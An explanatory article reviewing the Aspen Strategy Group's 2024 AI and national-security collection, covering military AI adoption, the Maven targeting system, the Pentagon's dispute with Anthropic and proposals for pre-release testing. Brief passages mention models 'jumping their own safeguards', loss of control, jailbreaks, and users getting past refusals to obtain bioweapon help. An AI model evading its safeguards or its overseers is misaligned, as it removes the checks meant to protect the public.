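# Intelligent Defense: the Aspen Strategy Group's 2024 collection on AI and national security

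## The collection, the workshop behind it and its authors

The Aspen Strategy Group's *Intelligent Defense* (2024) is a collection of fifteen short papers and op-eds about what artificial intelligence (AI) means for US national security. Its authors include a former defense secretary, a sitting senator, a Google executive, two newspaper columnists and one of the founders of modern AI research. The collection grew out of a closed meeting in Aspen, Colorado, in July 2024, and all but one of the pieces were published by October 16, about three weeks before the presidential election. Some authors want the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI much faster, and some want the government to test or regulate the most powerful systems. They disagree about whether the country should race China to AI that matches human beings.

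### The group and its summer workshop

The Aspen Strategy Group (ASG) is a policy program of the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that runs seminars and policy meetings. The group grew out of an annual meeting on arms control that the strategist Paul Doty started at the institute in 1971. By the early 1980s the meeting had become a forum for academics, experts and government officials, and in 1984 William Perry, Brent Scowcroft and Joseph Nye made it a formal group. Scowcroft had been national security adviser to a Republican president, and Perry would later be defense secretary to a Democratic one. Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, now chair the group, and Anja Manuel is its executive director.

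The Aspen Strategy Group's list of current members includes the former senator Sam Nunn, David Sanger of *The New York Times* and Chris Brose, president of the arms maker Anduril. Foundations, corporations and wealthy individuals pay for its work, and the group publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

Each summer the members and some invited experts spend several days on one national-security problem. Earlier workshops took up nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and the rise of China. The talks are off the record, so participants may not publish what the others say in the room. The founders set that rule, and the group credits it with drawing senior former officials of both parties. (The Aspen Security Forum, which the group also runs, is the public counterpart, with speakers on a stage.)

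The 40th workshop ran from July 19 to 22, 2024, and brought together over fifty people from government, universities, journalism and business. The organizers asked them how the United States could use AI to advance its interests in competition with China, Russia, Iran and others while working with allies to reduce the worst risks. According to the Aspen Strategy Group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2024* (2024), sessions covered the infrastructure and electricity that AI needs, changing threats, what the military should buy, and unmanned weapons. Eileen O'Connor recalls in *False Profits* (2024) that participants also discussed how adversaries could use AI to spread false information.

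No minutes are public, so outsiders know of the discussion only through selective accounts that participants later wrote under their own names. Graham Allison (2024), in *The National Insecurity of AI*, reports leaving with fifty pages of notes and draws six "initial takeaways" from them. The first is that nobody in the room knew how likely the gravest risks were or what to do about them.

### Nye's account of the discussion

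The nearest thing to an overview of the meeting is an op-ed by Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who had helped found the group and was its co-chair in 2024. Project Syndicate distributed it, and Arab News ran it as *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security* (2024) on August 5, two weeks after the workshop closed.

Nye starts from the idea that AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies, can do great good and great harm. He lists the benefits as a greater ability to sort through enormous amounts of intelligence data, stronger early-warning systems, better logistics, and the inspection of computer code for weaknesses. The dangers he lists are advances in autonomous weapons, accidental programming errors, and hostile AI systems that weaken cybersecurity. Cybersecurity belongs on both lists because a program that can find software flaws is useful to both defenders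 and attackers.

He gives most space to two dangers, one of which is biological. When countries agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, many believed such weapons were of little use because they could also harm the attacker's side. Nye thinks synthetic biology weakens that restraint, since it may become possible to design a weapon that harms one group and spares another. Terrorists may not care about the risk to their own side at all. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked with sarin, a gas that does not pass from person to person. Nye warns that a similar group today could use AI to develop a contagious virus. He quotes a RAND study that puts the marginal cost of recreating a virus similar to smallpox at as little as $100,000, and the cost of developing a complex vaccine at over $1 billion. By these estimates, attack can be far cheaper than defense, though neither figure isolates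 what AI adds.

The other danger is weapons that choose when to fire. More than a decade of talks at the United Nations has produced no ban. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and by Nye's account the Pentagon has long required a human in the decision-making loop before a weapon fires. But nobody has time to approve each shot against incoming missiles, and in Ukraine Russian jamming cuts the radio link, so Ukrainian forces program some devices to make the final decision themselves. Nye proposes a human "on the loop", meaning that people write tight limits into the code beforehand. The phrase more often describes a person who watches the machine and can stop it. Jamming cuts that person off too, leaving only the limits in the code, so much depends on how well the programmers foresaw battlefield conditions.

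Nye reports a consensus among the experts in Aspen that China was "a year or two behind the US", though the situation remained volatile. He divides the competition into data, engineers and computing power. China has few legal limits on the use of data, though ideology constrains some of it, and it has many bright young engineers. It lags most in advanced chips, where American export controls (government limits on what companies may sell abroad) restrict its access to the chips and to the Dutch machines that make them.

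There was "little optimism in Aspen" about arms control for AI, Nye adds, even though Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed the previous fall to hold talks on the subject. Allison likewise writes that many American strategists regard such talks with China as a fool's errand, though he disagrees. Nye finds some encouragement in the nuclear record, particularly the 1968 nonproliferation treaty, international inspections of civilian nuclear programs, and a 1978 agreement among the leading suppliers to restrain their most sensitive exports. He concedes that AI and nuclear technology differ in obvious ways. If the meeting of fifty people had one major conclusion, he writes, it was that governments need to move faster. That conclusion doesn't specify what they should do faster.

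### AGI, superintelligence and frontier models

Nye uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for machines so much smarter than humans that they might control us. Most specialists would call that artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for deterrence between states that build such systems, defines superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Yoshua Bengio, 2024) gives the more usual meaning of AGI, which is AI with human-level capabilities across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills. Bengio cites experts who think getting from AGI to ASI could take from a few months to a few years.

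Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025), a set of slides for a conference on financial risk, requires at least human level on *all* cognitive tasks. A system could meet the 2024 wording and still fall short of that. So two people who give different dates for AGI may be using different definitions rather than disagreeing about the technology.

The loose use of "AGI" matters when a recommendation depends on the term. Jennifer Ewbank (2024), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, calls it a national security imperative for the United States to reach AGI first. Daniel Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, associates the term with runaway computers that people cannot control. Ewbank's recommendation would seem very strange to a reader who understood AGI in Poneman's sense.

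A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's o1 was one in the fall of 2024. It was released in September, after the workshop but in time for Bengio to discuss it.

### From fourteen pieces to fifteen

The collection followed a 2023 collection on technology and defense strategy, and the group assembled it in much the same way. According to its press release, *The New Battlefield; AI and the Future of Global Warfare* (2024), seven people contributed papers: Bengio, Ewbank, Poneman, Allison, O'Connor, Senator Chris Coons and Kent Walker. Another seven had published op-eds in outside outlets after the meeting: Nye, Manuel, Mark Esper, David Petraeus, David Ignatius, Nicholas Kristof and Steve Bowsher.

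An earlier copy of the contents page lists only these fourteen pieces. The current page, under the same date of October 16, 2024, adds a fifteenth, *Deploying AI for Strategic Impact* (2025), by Pentagon officials Douglas Beck and Radha Plumb. The text is on the website of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and is dated January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office. No earlier publication is on record. A graphic in the post is labeled "DIU CDAO Intelligent Defense", which suggests that Beck and Plumb had the collection in mind. There is also a precedent for late additions. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Rapid Technological Change and Its Impact on U.S. National Security Strategy* (2023) has an October 2023 release date but includes a piece by Beck from February 2024.

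The other fourteen pieces came out before anyone knew who would win the presidential election, and Poneman, for one, addresses advice to "the next president."

Manuel's own interpretation, given in the press release, is that the authors "show that it is possible to both innovate and regulate responsibly". According to a disclaimer on the contents page, the authors' opinions are their own, and the compilation does not reflect the views of all the participants, the ASG or the Aspen Institute. The collection therefore has no joint recommendations, and nobody voted on its contents.

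### What the authors do for a living

Several authors give advice on matters in which they have, or recently had, a professional stake. Kent Walker (2024), in *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity*, sets out what good regulation of AI would look like. He is Google's president of global affairs and oversees its legal and government-affairs teams, and the rules he discusses would apply to the company. Poneman wants the government to speed up the deployment of advanced nuclear reactors, and until 2023 he ran Centrus Energy, a supplier of nuclear fuel. Before that he was second-in-command at the Department of Energy, and he now recommends that the department play a larger part in AI.

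Some authors who press the Pentagon to buy new technology faster also invest in technology. Esper works at Red Cell Partners, an investment firm with a national security practice. The firm reposted his op-ed, *America's Future Advantage Depends on Quick Adoption of Advanced Tech* (2024), after it ran in Military Times. Petraeus is a partner at the investment firm KKR. Bowsher heads In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that finds technology for the intelligence agencies. Ewbank, who left the CIA early in 2024, advises clients through her own firm, and Manuel is a principal in a consulting firm with Rice and the former defense secretary Robert Gates.

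Officials have stakes as well. Beck and Plumb describe the work of the two offices they ran. Beck came to his from Apple, where he had worked under the chief executive for thirteen years (Beck 2024, *DIU 3.0*). In *AI Deepfakes*, Chris Coons (2024) urges Congress to pass a bill he co-sponsored against deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings or images of things that real people never said or did. Bengio, who directs a research institute in Montreal, asks for major public investment in research on safe AI.

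These ties do not make the advice wrong. In most cases the job that creates the tie is also why the author knows the subject, and the papers end with descriptions of their authors' careers. But a reader should want independent evidence when a recommendation would serve its author's interests.

In the table, a "paper" is a piece written for the collection and an "op-ed" is one that first appeared elsewhere.

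| Piece | Author | Post or background in 2024 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and National Security | Joseph Nye | ASG co-chair; former dean of the Harvard Kennedy School | Op-ed (Project Syndicate) |
| It's Time for Limited, Mandatory Testing for AI | Anja Manuel | ASG executive director; consultant | Op-ed |
| Implications of Artificial General Intelligence for National and International Security | Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist, Université de Montréal; Turing Award winner | Paper |
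| AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity | Kent Walker | President of global affairs, Google and Alphabet | Paper |
| No Manhattan Project for AI, but Maybe a Los Alamos | David Ignatius | Columnist, *The Washington Post* | Op-ed |
| Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa | Daniel Poneman | Former head of Centrus Energy; former deputy secretary of energy | Paper |
| The National Insecurity of AI | Graham Allison | Professor of government, Harvard; former assistant secretary of defense | Paper |
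| AI Deepfakes | Chris Coons | Democratic senator from Delaware; ASG member | Paper |
| America's Future Advantage Depends on Quick Adoption of Advanced Tech | Mark Esper | Former secretary of defense; Red Cell Partners | Op-ed (Military Times) |
| Ukraine's Lessons for the Pentagon | David Petraeus, with Andy Yakulis | Petraeus: retired general, former CIA director, KKR partner | Op-ed |
| Deploying AI for Strategic Impact | Douglas Beck and Radha Plumb | Director of the Defense Innovation Unit; Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | Late addition (Defense Innovation Unit website, January 2025) |
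| AI and the New World of Security Innovation | Steve Bowsher | Head of In-Q-Tel | Op-ed |
| The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community | Jennifer Ewbank | CIA deputy director for digital innovation until early 2024; adviser | Paper |
| False Profits | Eileen O'Connor | Senior vice president, Rockefeller Foundation; former journalist | Paper |
| A.I. May Save Us or May Construct Viruses to Kill Us | Nicholas Kristof | Columnist, *The New York Times* | Op-ed |

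### Reception

No substantial review of the collection as a whole seems to exist. The clearest sign of outside interest is *Navigating National Security in the age of AI*, a podcast episode from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in which Manuel discussed the pieces. It came out on November 4, 2024, the day before the election. Otherwise the pieces circulated mostly through their authors' own institutions and websites. Harvard's Belfer Center, which Allison used to direct, reposted his paper, and Bengio put his on his personal website. In July 2025 Petraeus, Manuel and Walker appeared together on an AI panel, *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era*, at the Aspen Security Forum, the group's own public conference.

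## The case for faster adoption of AI by the military and intelligence agencies

Five pieces in the collection argue that the United States is in more danger from adopting AI too slowly than too fast. They argue that useful AI already exists, mostly in commercial companies, but the way the government buys, tests and organizes keeps it from the soldiers and spies who need it. Their remedies and the quality of their evidence vary considerably.

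### Ukraine as the model

Mark Esper, the former defense secretary, recalls in his Military Times op-ed that when he was a platoon leader, it took a couple of infantrymen to destroy a tank, from 3,750 meters away at most. A drone can now do this from much farther away, more reliably and for less money. Esper writes that over 10,000 Russian vehicles have been destroyed in Ukraine, nearly a third of them tanks, and that drones destroyed many of them. He gives no source for the count and doesn't say how many were destroyed by drones rather than by artillery, mines or missiles. He also cites an unnamed former US official at the Aspen workshop, who said that Kyiv was acquiring well over 50,000 drones a month.

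Esper argues that software matters as much as numbers. Ukrainian units can rewrite a drone's code when the enemy changes tactics, while many American weapons are limited for decades by their hardware. He wants the Pentagon to spend far more on AI and robotics, adopt commercial standards, gather its data in one central repository, and build and test prototypes more aggressively. He doesn't give a sum, deadline or named program for any of this. He also wants commanders to deploy systems they need even when they are less than 100% confident in them. This is reasonable, since no test gives complete confidence, but he doesn't say how much confidence is enough, or whether supply-planning software and a weapon should meet the same standard. He would keep the ethical principles for AI that he issued as defense secretary in 2020.

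David Petraeus wrote *Ukraine's Lessons for the Pentagon* with Andy Yakulis, a former Army special operations officer. That same fall he told Pak and Arredondo (2024), in *A Conversation with General David H. Petraeus on Strategic Military Leadership*, that Ukraine's innovations were a model for future conflicts. At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025, he said Ukraine's top commander had told him that Ukrainian forces used almost 7,000 drones in a single day, and that he expected the country to produce 3.5 million unmanned systems. He also said that drones costing about $1 million had damaged or destroyed Russian strategic aircraft worth $5 billion to $7 billion. Ukraine had also restructured its units for drones, with a drone platoon in every company, a drone company in every battalion and a drone battalion in every brigade.

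Petraeus wants the American military to move from a few large, expensive and heavily manned platforms to vast numbers of unmanned ones, which algorithms would increasingly steer. He would keep some big platforms for other kinds of war. He thinks the obstacle is political, because the services, the contractors and Congress all have an interest in existing weapons, bases and maintenance contracts. He also complained that the US Army had no team on the ground in Ukraine to study the fighting. He said an observer who leaves for three months comes back to find a breakthrough already in use, such as drones that trail a fiber-optic cable so that jamming cannot cut their link to the pilot.

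### Inside the Pentagon

The most concrete example in the five pieces, from Beck and Plumb (2025), concerns the Navy's unmanned underwater vehicles that hunt for mines. When the Navy moved the vehicles to different waters, their image-recognition software began to report mines that weren't there. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, in which a model trained on pictures of one place makes new kinds of mistakes in another. A technology company would add the new pictures to the training data, retrain the model, test it and send out an update. But the Pentagon keeps its networks separate for security, so people had to fly hard drives around, and an update took six months. The Defense Innovation Unit ran a competition for commercial tools that automate these steps, and in an exercise the tools helped cut the delay to a few days.

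This is good evidence that the department's own procedures caused the delay and that ordinary commercial software could remove most of it. Beck and Plumb, whose offices ran the project, measure only speed and do not report how many false alarms remained after the faster updates.

They ask suppliers to provide open interfaces, so that other programs can reach the suppliers' data and services. They also want each AI model delivered with test cases, so that the buyer can check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. And they want the government to be able to get taxpayer-funded data out of suppliers' platforms without a fight. Under a scheme called Open DAGIR, which applies the same idea to whole systems, the government owns the data infrastructure, contractors operate it, and developers build applications on top.

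Beck and Plumb also describe a new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to bring frontier models into use. According to a Pentagon news item on the 315th Airlift Wing's website, Plumb had announced the cell in December 2024 with four pilot projects applying generative AI to combat and office work. They think the harder step is practice, which requires troops and commanders to use the tools every day, record how they fail and adjust their plans.

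Steve Bowsher makes a thinner case in *AI and the New World of Security Innovation*. He writes that he watched a decade of false dawns in AI but that the current progress is real, because data, storage, chips and algorithms have all matured together. He sees the intelligence agencies' problem as "filter failure" rather than too much information. AI assistants could pick out what matters, translate it and pass it on, and models trained on people's past behavior could predict what they will do next and guide intelligence collection. He offers no figures to support these claims. His one clear demand is for investment in defenses against hostile AI, including research into how models reach their conclusions. Bowsher has since told Axios that his organization, In-Q-Tel, would make fewer, larger investments in areas such as autonomy, critical infrastructure and supplying forces under attack (*In-Q-Tel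 pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage*, 2026).

### AI in intelligence work

Jennifer Ewbank describes AI tools she knows from her time at the CIA. In routine use, AI sorts incoming material by importance, translates it and transcribes recordings, which gives analysts more time to think about the contents. Her main example is OSIRIS, a platform that the CIA's Open Source Enterprise built and shares widely with other agencies. OSIRIS uses a large language model to summarize open-source intelligence, which is information anyone could lawfully obtain, such as news and public posts. Officers can then question a chatbot about the material.

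Ewbank stresses that OSIRIS "does not produce analytic products", meaning finished assessments of the kind that reach the president. In Ewbank's scheme, a human specialist still writes these, and the chatbot helps the specialist sharpen an argument, question an assumption or try out another scenario. A person remains answerable for the judgment, but the model still influences it, because its summaries determine which of ten thousand items the analyst sees, and an analyst can't easily notice what a summary has left out. Ewbank doesn't say how often OSIRIS omits or misstates something important, or how the CIA checks.

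AI also helps with spying that relies on human sources. It can identify people who might make useful sources, known as targeting, and piece together a person's "pattern of life" from their digital traces. The same methods help an officer judge what surveillance they will face in a foreign city. Ewbank doesn't expect machines to replace human sources, since some secrets exist only in the minds of dictators and terrorists. In cyber defense, software can respond to a break-in faster than people can, before human experts take over.

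She warns that agencies that fail to master AI "risk obsolescence and irrelevance", perhaps soon. She wants computing power near where officers collect information, and models that combine satellite imagery, intercepted signals and reports from human sources. She also wants "counter-AI" work, which includes studying what adversaries' systems can do, protecting American systems from tampering, and countering cyberattacks and disinformation that use AI.

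The case for urgency relies heavily on poorly sourced claims about China and Russia. Ewbank writes that China uses AI to harvest Americans' personal data, to combine stolen data from many sources, and to spread propaganda. She says Russia is developing AI to merge data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and uses AI to write more convincing phishing emails, though sanctions slow its progress. She gives a source only for the claim about harvesting personal data, and cites it only as "FBI reports". Her call to reach AGI before China relies on all of these claims. As a former CIA official, she may well know more than she can publish, but readers can't tell which claims rest on secret evidence and which repeat common opinion.

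### Buying reform and the drone money

Much of what the Pentagon authors asked for became official policy within two years. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an Acquisition Transformation Strategy that calls for buying faster and judging programs by what they deliver, though late budgets and stopgap funding have hampered it. An AI strategy followed in January 2026. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, the AI strategy calls for more computing power and more accessible data, and it gives Plumb's former office the job of "eliminating blockers", where blockers are rules that hinder trying out and fielding AI.

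The two offices that Beck and Plumb described later lost some of their independence. Plumb's former office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but in 2025 the department put it under the undersecretary for research and engineering. Some analysts feared that this would bury its work, while Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, says the change lets it move faster (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026). The Defense Innovation Unit came under the same undersecretary. Mike Brown, its former director, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the old collection of innovation offices had become confusing. Beck reportedly resigned in August 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). Plumb had left office by April 2025, when she warned that the United States might cede its technological lead to China unless it deployed AI faster (Defense One, *'All hands on deck' moment in the US-China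 AI race*, 2025).

The Pentagon has had less success with drones. Under its Replicator program, announced in 2023, it promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years but delivered hundreds, Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs*. They blame a focus on hardware, according to *Pentagon's Replicator program promises thousands of autonomous systems, delivers only hundreds*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. The military has no joint doctrine for how formations of autonomous machines should fight, and no major command is responsible for writing one.

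The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare. That is about 24,000% more than the year before, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), which implies a previous figure of under $230 million. A second Small Wars Journal article reports that the money is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Petraeus and Flanagan welcomed the investment but warned in *The Hill* that it could become a $55 billion mistake. They wrote that a drone without trained operators, maintenance, suitable units and a concept for using it "is an asset on a spreadsheet" (quoted in Small Wars Journal).

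At the 2025 forum, Petraeus mostly blamed vested interests and the procurement system, and he said the government's cost-cutting team should have gone after military procurement instead of the foreign-aid agency. By April 2026 he was saying that procurement reform would not be enough. He said in CBS News' *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn "whole new concept of warfare" from Ukraine* that giving fifty drones to an armored battalion didn't count as innovation. He would replace such battalions with drone battalions. In September he told an audience at the House of Lords that the Pentagon had undermined its technical advantages by failing to develop strategies for them, according to The National's *Ex-CIA chief David Petraeus warns US has technology but no strategy* (2026).

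Yakulis (2026), his 2024 co-author, writes that uniformed personnel won't be able to meet the demand for drone operators for years to come, and that buying hardware won't fix this. He has a commercial interest in the argument as chief executive of Vector, a company he helped found because he thought military training was failing to keep pace.

How far Ukraine's experience applies elsewhere is still debated. In January 2026 a deputy defense minister announced plans for more than seven million drones that year, the Modern War Institute at West Point reports, which works out to over ten times the monthly rate that Esper's former official gave in 2024. Ukraine can do this partly because it lets individual military units buy their own equipment through a simple electronic system, as CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* describes. But the Modern War Institute's *Beyond FPVs* argues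 that small drones steered through an onboard camera have drawn attention away from the war's other lessons. American-made drones largely failed to perform in Ukraine, according to another Small Wars Journal article. And the war that most worries the Pentagon would be fought over the Taiwan Strait, which Petraeus himself describes as 110 miles of open ocean, too far for most of the cheap drones now used over Ukraine's trenches to cross.

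### Maven and the strike on Minab

The Iran war of 2026 tested AI in a different role, choosing targets. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to detect objects in drone video with software. It is now a system, supplied by the software company Palantir, that combines intelligence and helps officers plan strikes. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Over 38 days it helped identify and coordinate attacks on 13,000 targets, a defense official said in GovCIO Media's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation*. The official offered this as a model for the whole department.

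A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. But someone has to check every target against recent intelligence, and faster software doesn't by itself provide more people competent to do this.

One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek writes that press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the war began.

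The argument about speed depends heavily on which explanation is right. An outdated record of what a building contains would also mislead a planner using a paper map, and the remedy would be fresher data, which advocates of faster adoption already want. If officers skipped checks because they trusted the software, or because the pace left them no time, then speed contributed to the children's deaths. The reported warnings suggest that some people had doubts, but do not explain why others disregarded them.

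Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. An officer who makes the final decision can still rely too much on AI by approving a target on the screen without examining it. Petraeus expects human involvement to shrink further. At the 2025 forum he first predicted a human "on the loop", as Nye proposes, and later said that humans might hardly be there at all.

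### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Beck and Plumb wrote that the Defense Department "simply cannot achieve this" without close partnership with commercial companies. By 2026 the department was in court against one of those partners, Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

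In August 2026 a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

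Both sides have serious arguments. A military that plans operations around a model needs to know that the supplier won't change or withhold it during a war, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. A developer may know better than the buyer where its model is unreliable, and companies can ordinarily refuse to sell for purposes they object to. Google did so in 2018, when it chose not to renew its Maven contract after employees protested.

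The conditions that Beck and Plumb set for suppliers don't settle who decides what a model may do. Open interfaces and government ownership of data do make it easier to replace one company's model with another's, which is useful in a dispute. But the appeals court's worry about influence is hard to confine to Anthropic, because few companies build frontier models and any developer can change how its model behaves by updating it.

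### The adopters' reply

Supporters of faster adoption can answer that slow institutions also cause deaths. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American maps and databases did not record the embassy's move. No AI chose that target, and a system that checked the address against current sources might have caught the mistake. On this view, the military should update its target records as quickly as the mine-hunting project updated its models.

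Supporters of faster adoption can also point to how quickly adversaries adapt. According to Hvylya's *Ukraine updates drone software every two weeks, NATO takes 20 months*, Petraeus and Flanagan write that Ukrainian drone units update their software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine. Russia learns on the same battlefield. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that American procurement still cannot match the speed at which China and Russia adapt, and that this would be a problem even if China were no longer the Pentagon's first priority. Waiting for perfect systems may be little safer, because a country that waits may have to improvise with untested ones once a war starts.

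That argument strongly supports practicing early and often, as Beck and Plumb recommend. It is a weaker defense of fielding target-selection software at the pace of the Iran campaign, because practice improves a system only if people count the errors and act on them. Public figures for Maven include the number of targets, but the Pentagon has not released figures on how many were wrong.

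## The dispute over testing and regulating AI

The contributors who want soldiers and spies to use AI sooner say little about what the law should require of the companies that build it. Anja Manuel and Kent Walker disagree on that question. Manuel wants governments to make developers submit their largest models to safety tests. Walker, of Google, would have the agencies that already oversee fields such as banking and medicine regulate the use of AI in those fields.

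### Manuel, Kristof and the biological danger

Manuel argues from the history of drug law in her Financial Times op-ed, *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*. Charlatans in the 19th century sold medicines that killed many thousands of people, and the United States and Europe gradually responded with safety laws and regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration. New drugs must now be thoroughly tested before they are sold, and she sees no reason to treat AI differently. She proposes testing only the largest models and is concerned with severe risks to national security.

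At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025 she listed cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and a model "jumping its own safeguards", which is close to the loss of control that Bengio fears. She held up Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models before release, as an example. The comparison with drugs also implies that if a model failed a test, its developer would have to fix the fault before putting the model on the market.

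Nicholas Kristof discusses the biological danger at more length in *Artificial intelligence may save us or may construct viruses to kill us*, a column reprinted in the Deccan Herald. He cites the president of RAND as saying that, with the help of AI, a virus that could kill millions could be made for under $100,000, which is close to the price Nye quotes. But Kristof also says a research team spent $100,000 some years earlier to make horsepox, a cousin of smallpox. That team didn't have today's AI, so the laboratory work is cheap for experts even without it. The open question is whether AI lets people with less training do the same.

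A former senior health official from the Trump administration told Axios that AI lets people "with some limited experience" run experiments with a better chance of success (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026). Perrigo (2025), in *In the Loop*, reported a study of top experts which found that recent AI could make human-caused pandemics five times more likely than a year before. The figure is a judgment, since such pandemics are too rare to count.

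Developers rate this danger themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. Two months later OpenAI rated its ChatGPT Agent "high" for biological capability, meaning it might help a novice create a known threat. Both companies called their decisions precautionary and said they had no definitive proof that their models could give such help. In each case the company wrote the scale, judged the results and decided what safeguards the rating required.

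The best evidence for outside testing comes from Britain. According to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, the British institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, all repaired before the model's release in 2025. A user who gets past a model's refusals is still far from making a weapon, but these faults were in a product nearly ready for release. OpenAI gave the institute access voluntarily. In the spring of 2024, neither OpenAI nor Meta had reportedly done so for its next models, and a legal duty would prevent companies from withholding access.

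However, limiting the duty to the largest models leaves a gap. In August 2026, scientists at the Arc Institute in California reported the first new kinds of viruses created with AI, according to Zimmer (2026) in *The New York Times*. The viruses kill the bacterium *E. coli* and could be useful in medicine. The scientists used a model that had learned patterns in DNA, which a rule written for the biggest chatbots might not cover. Some developers of biological models have promised to test for dangerous capabilities before release and to buy synthetic DNA only from approved kinds of suppliers, according to *AI and biosecurity* (2024). The second promise matters because a virus designed on a computer cannot cause harm until someone makes it.

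### Walker's case for regulating uses

Walker wants regulators to focus on what an AI system produces and the harm it does, instead of "micromanaging fast-evolving computer science". He thinks the country doesn't need a single AI agency, just as it doesn't need a "Department of Engines". Banking and pharmaceuticals have different problems, so he would have each agency learn enough about AI to handle its own field. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, would serve as a hub of expertise for the other agencies.

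He would also divide legal liability. Developers would be responsible for using reasonable processes and explaining their models' limits. Deployers, the companies that put a model into a product, would be responsible for misuse they control, as would users. He argues that a developer can't anticipate everything people will do with a general-purpose tool. The arrangement would suit Google as a developer, though Google also deploys AI in its own products.

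Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for a bank that uses it to judge loans. The bank knows its customers, the regulator knows the bank, and someone who was wrongly refused can complain. This approach is much weaker against Kristof's terrorist, who answers to no agency and wouldn't be deterred by a lawsuit. Once a contagious virus is spreading, a regulator would be too late to stop it, so a safeguard has to work earlier, either in the model or at the companies that sell the materials.

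Cost is another reason to regulate the developer. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie considers a rule that models must resist jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. A government could impose this rule once, on the few companies able to meet it, instead of on thousands of businesses that can't.

But testing may not be enough either. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, despite testing. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) built an economic model in which AI's harms to others are very uncertain, and found that mandatory testing alone falls short of the best outcome for society. When tests are cheap, adding liability for developers comes close to it. The result is theoretical, but it counts against both Aspen authors, since Manuel's remedy is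 testing and Walker places much of the liability on parties other than developers.

Manuel and Walker sounded closer at the 2025 forum. Walker said Google builds "hard guardrails" into its models against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has teams that try to break them. He also described a model that could recognize speech at a distance. Google feared that people would use it for surveillance, so it published only the part that helps people with hearing problems at close range. These are all checks before release, but the company decides when a model passes. Manuel had called for a mandate in her op-ed, but at the forum she praised the voluntary tests that Google and others accept, and spoke of a "groundswell" for testing before a disaster. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, endorsed testing before release, according to Marcus in *Demis Hassabis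 endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. The remaining dispute is over whether the law should compel the tests and who may stop a release.

### How far the drug comparison holds

Manuel concedes that an "FDA for AI" may be a blunt metaphor, a phrase she takes from the AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024). The experts the institute consulted preferred to ask which FDA methods suit each stage of building and selling AI. Drug companies have to prove that their drugs are both safe and effective, but the experts noted that nobody agrees on what it would mean for an AI model to be effective.

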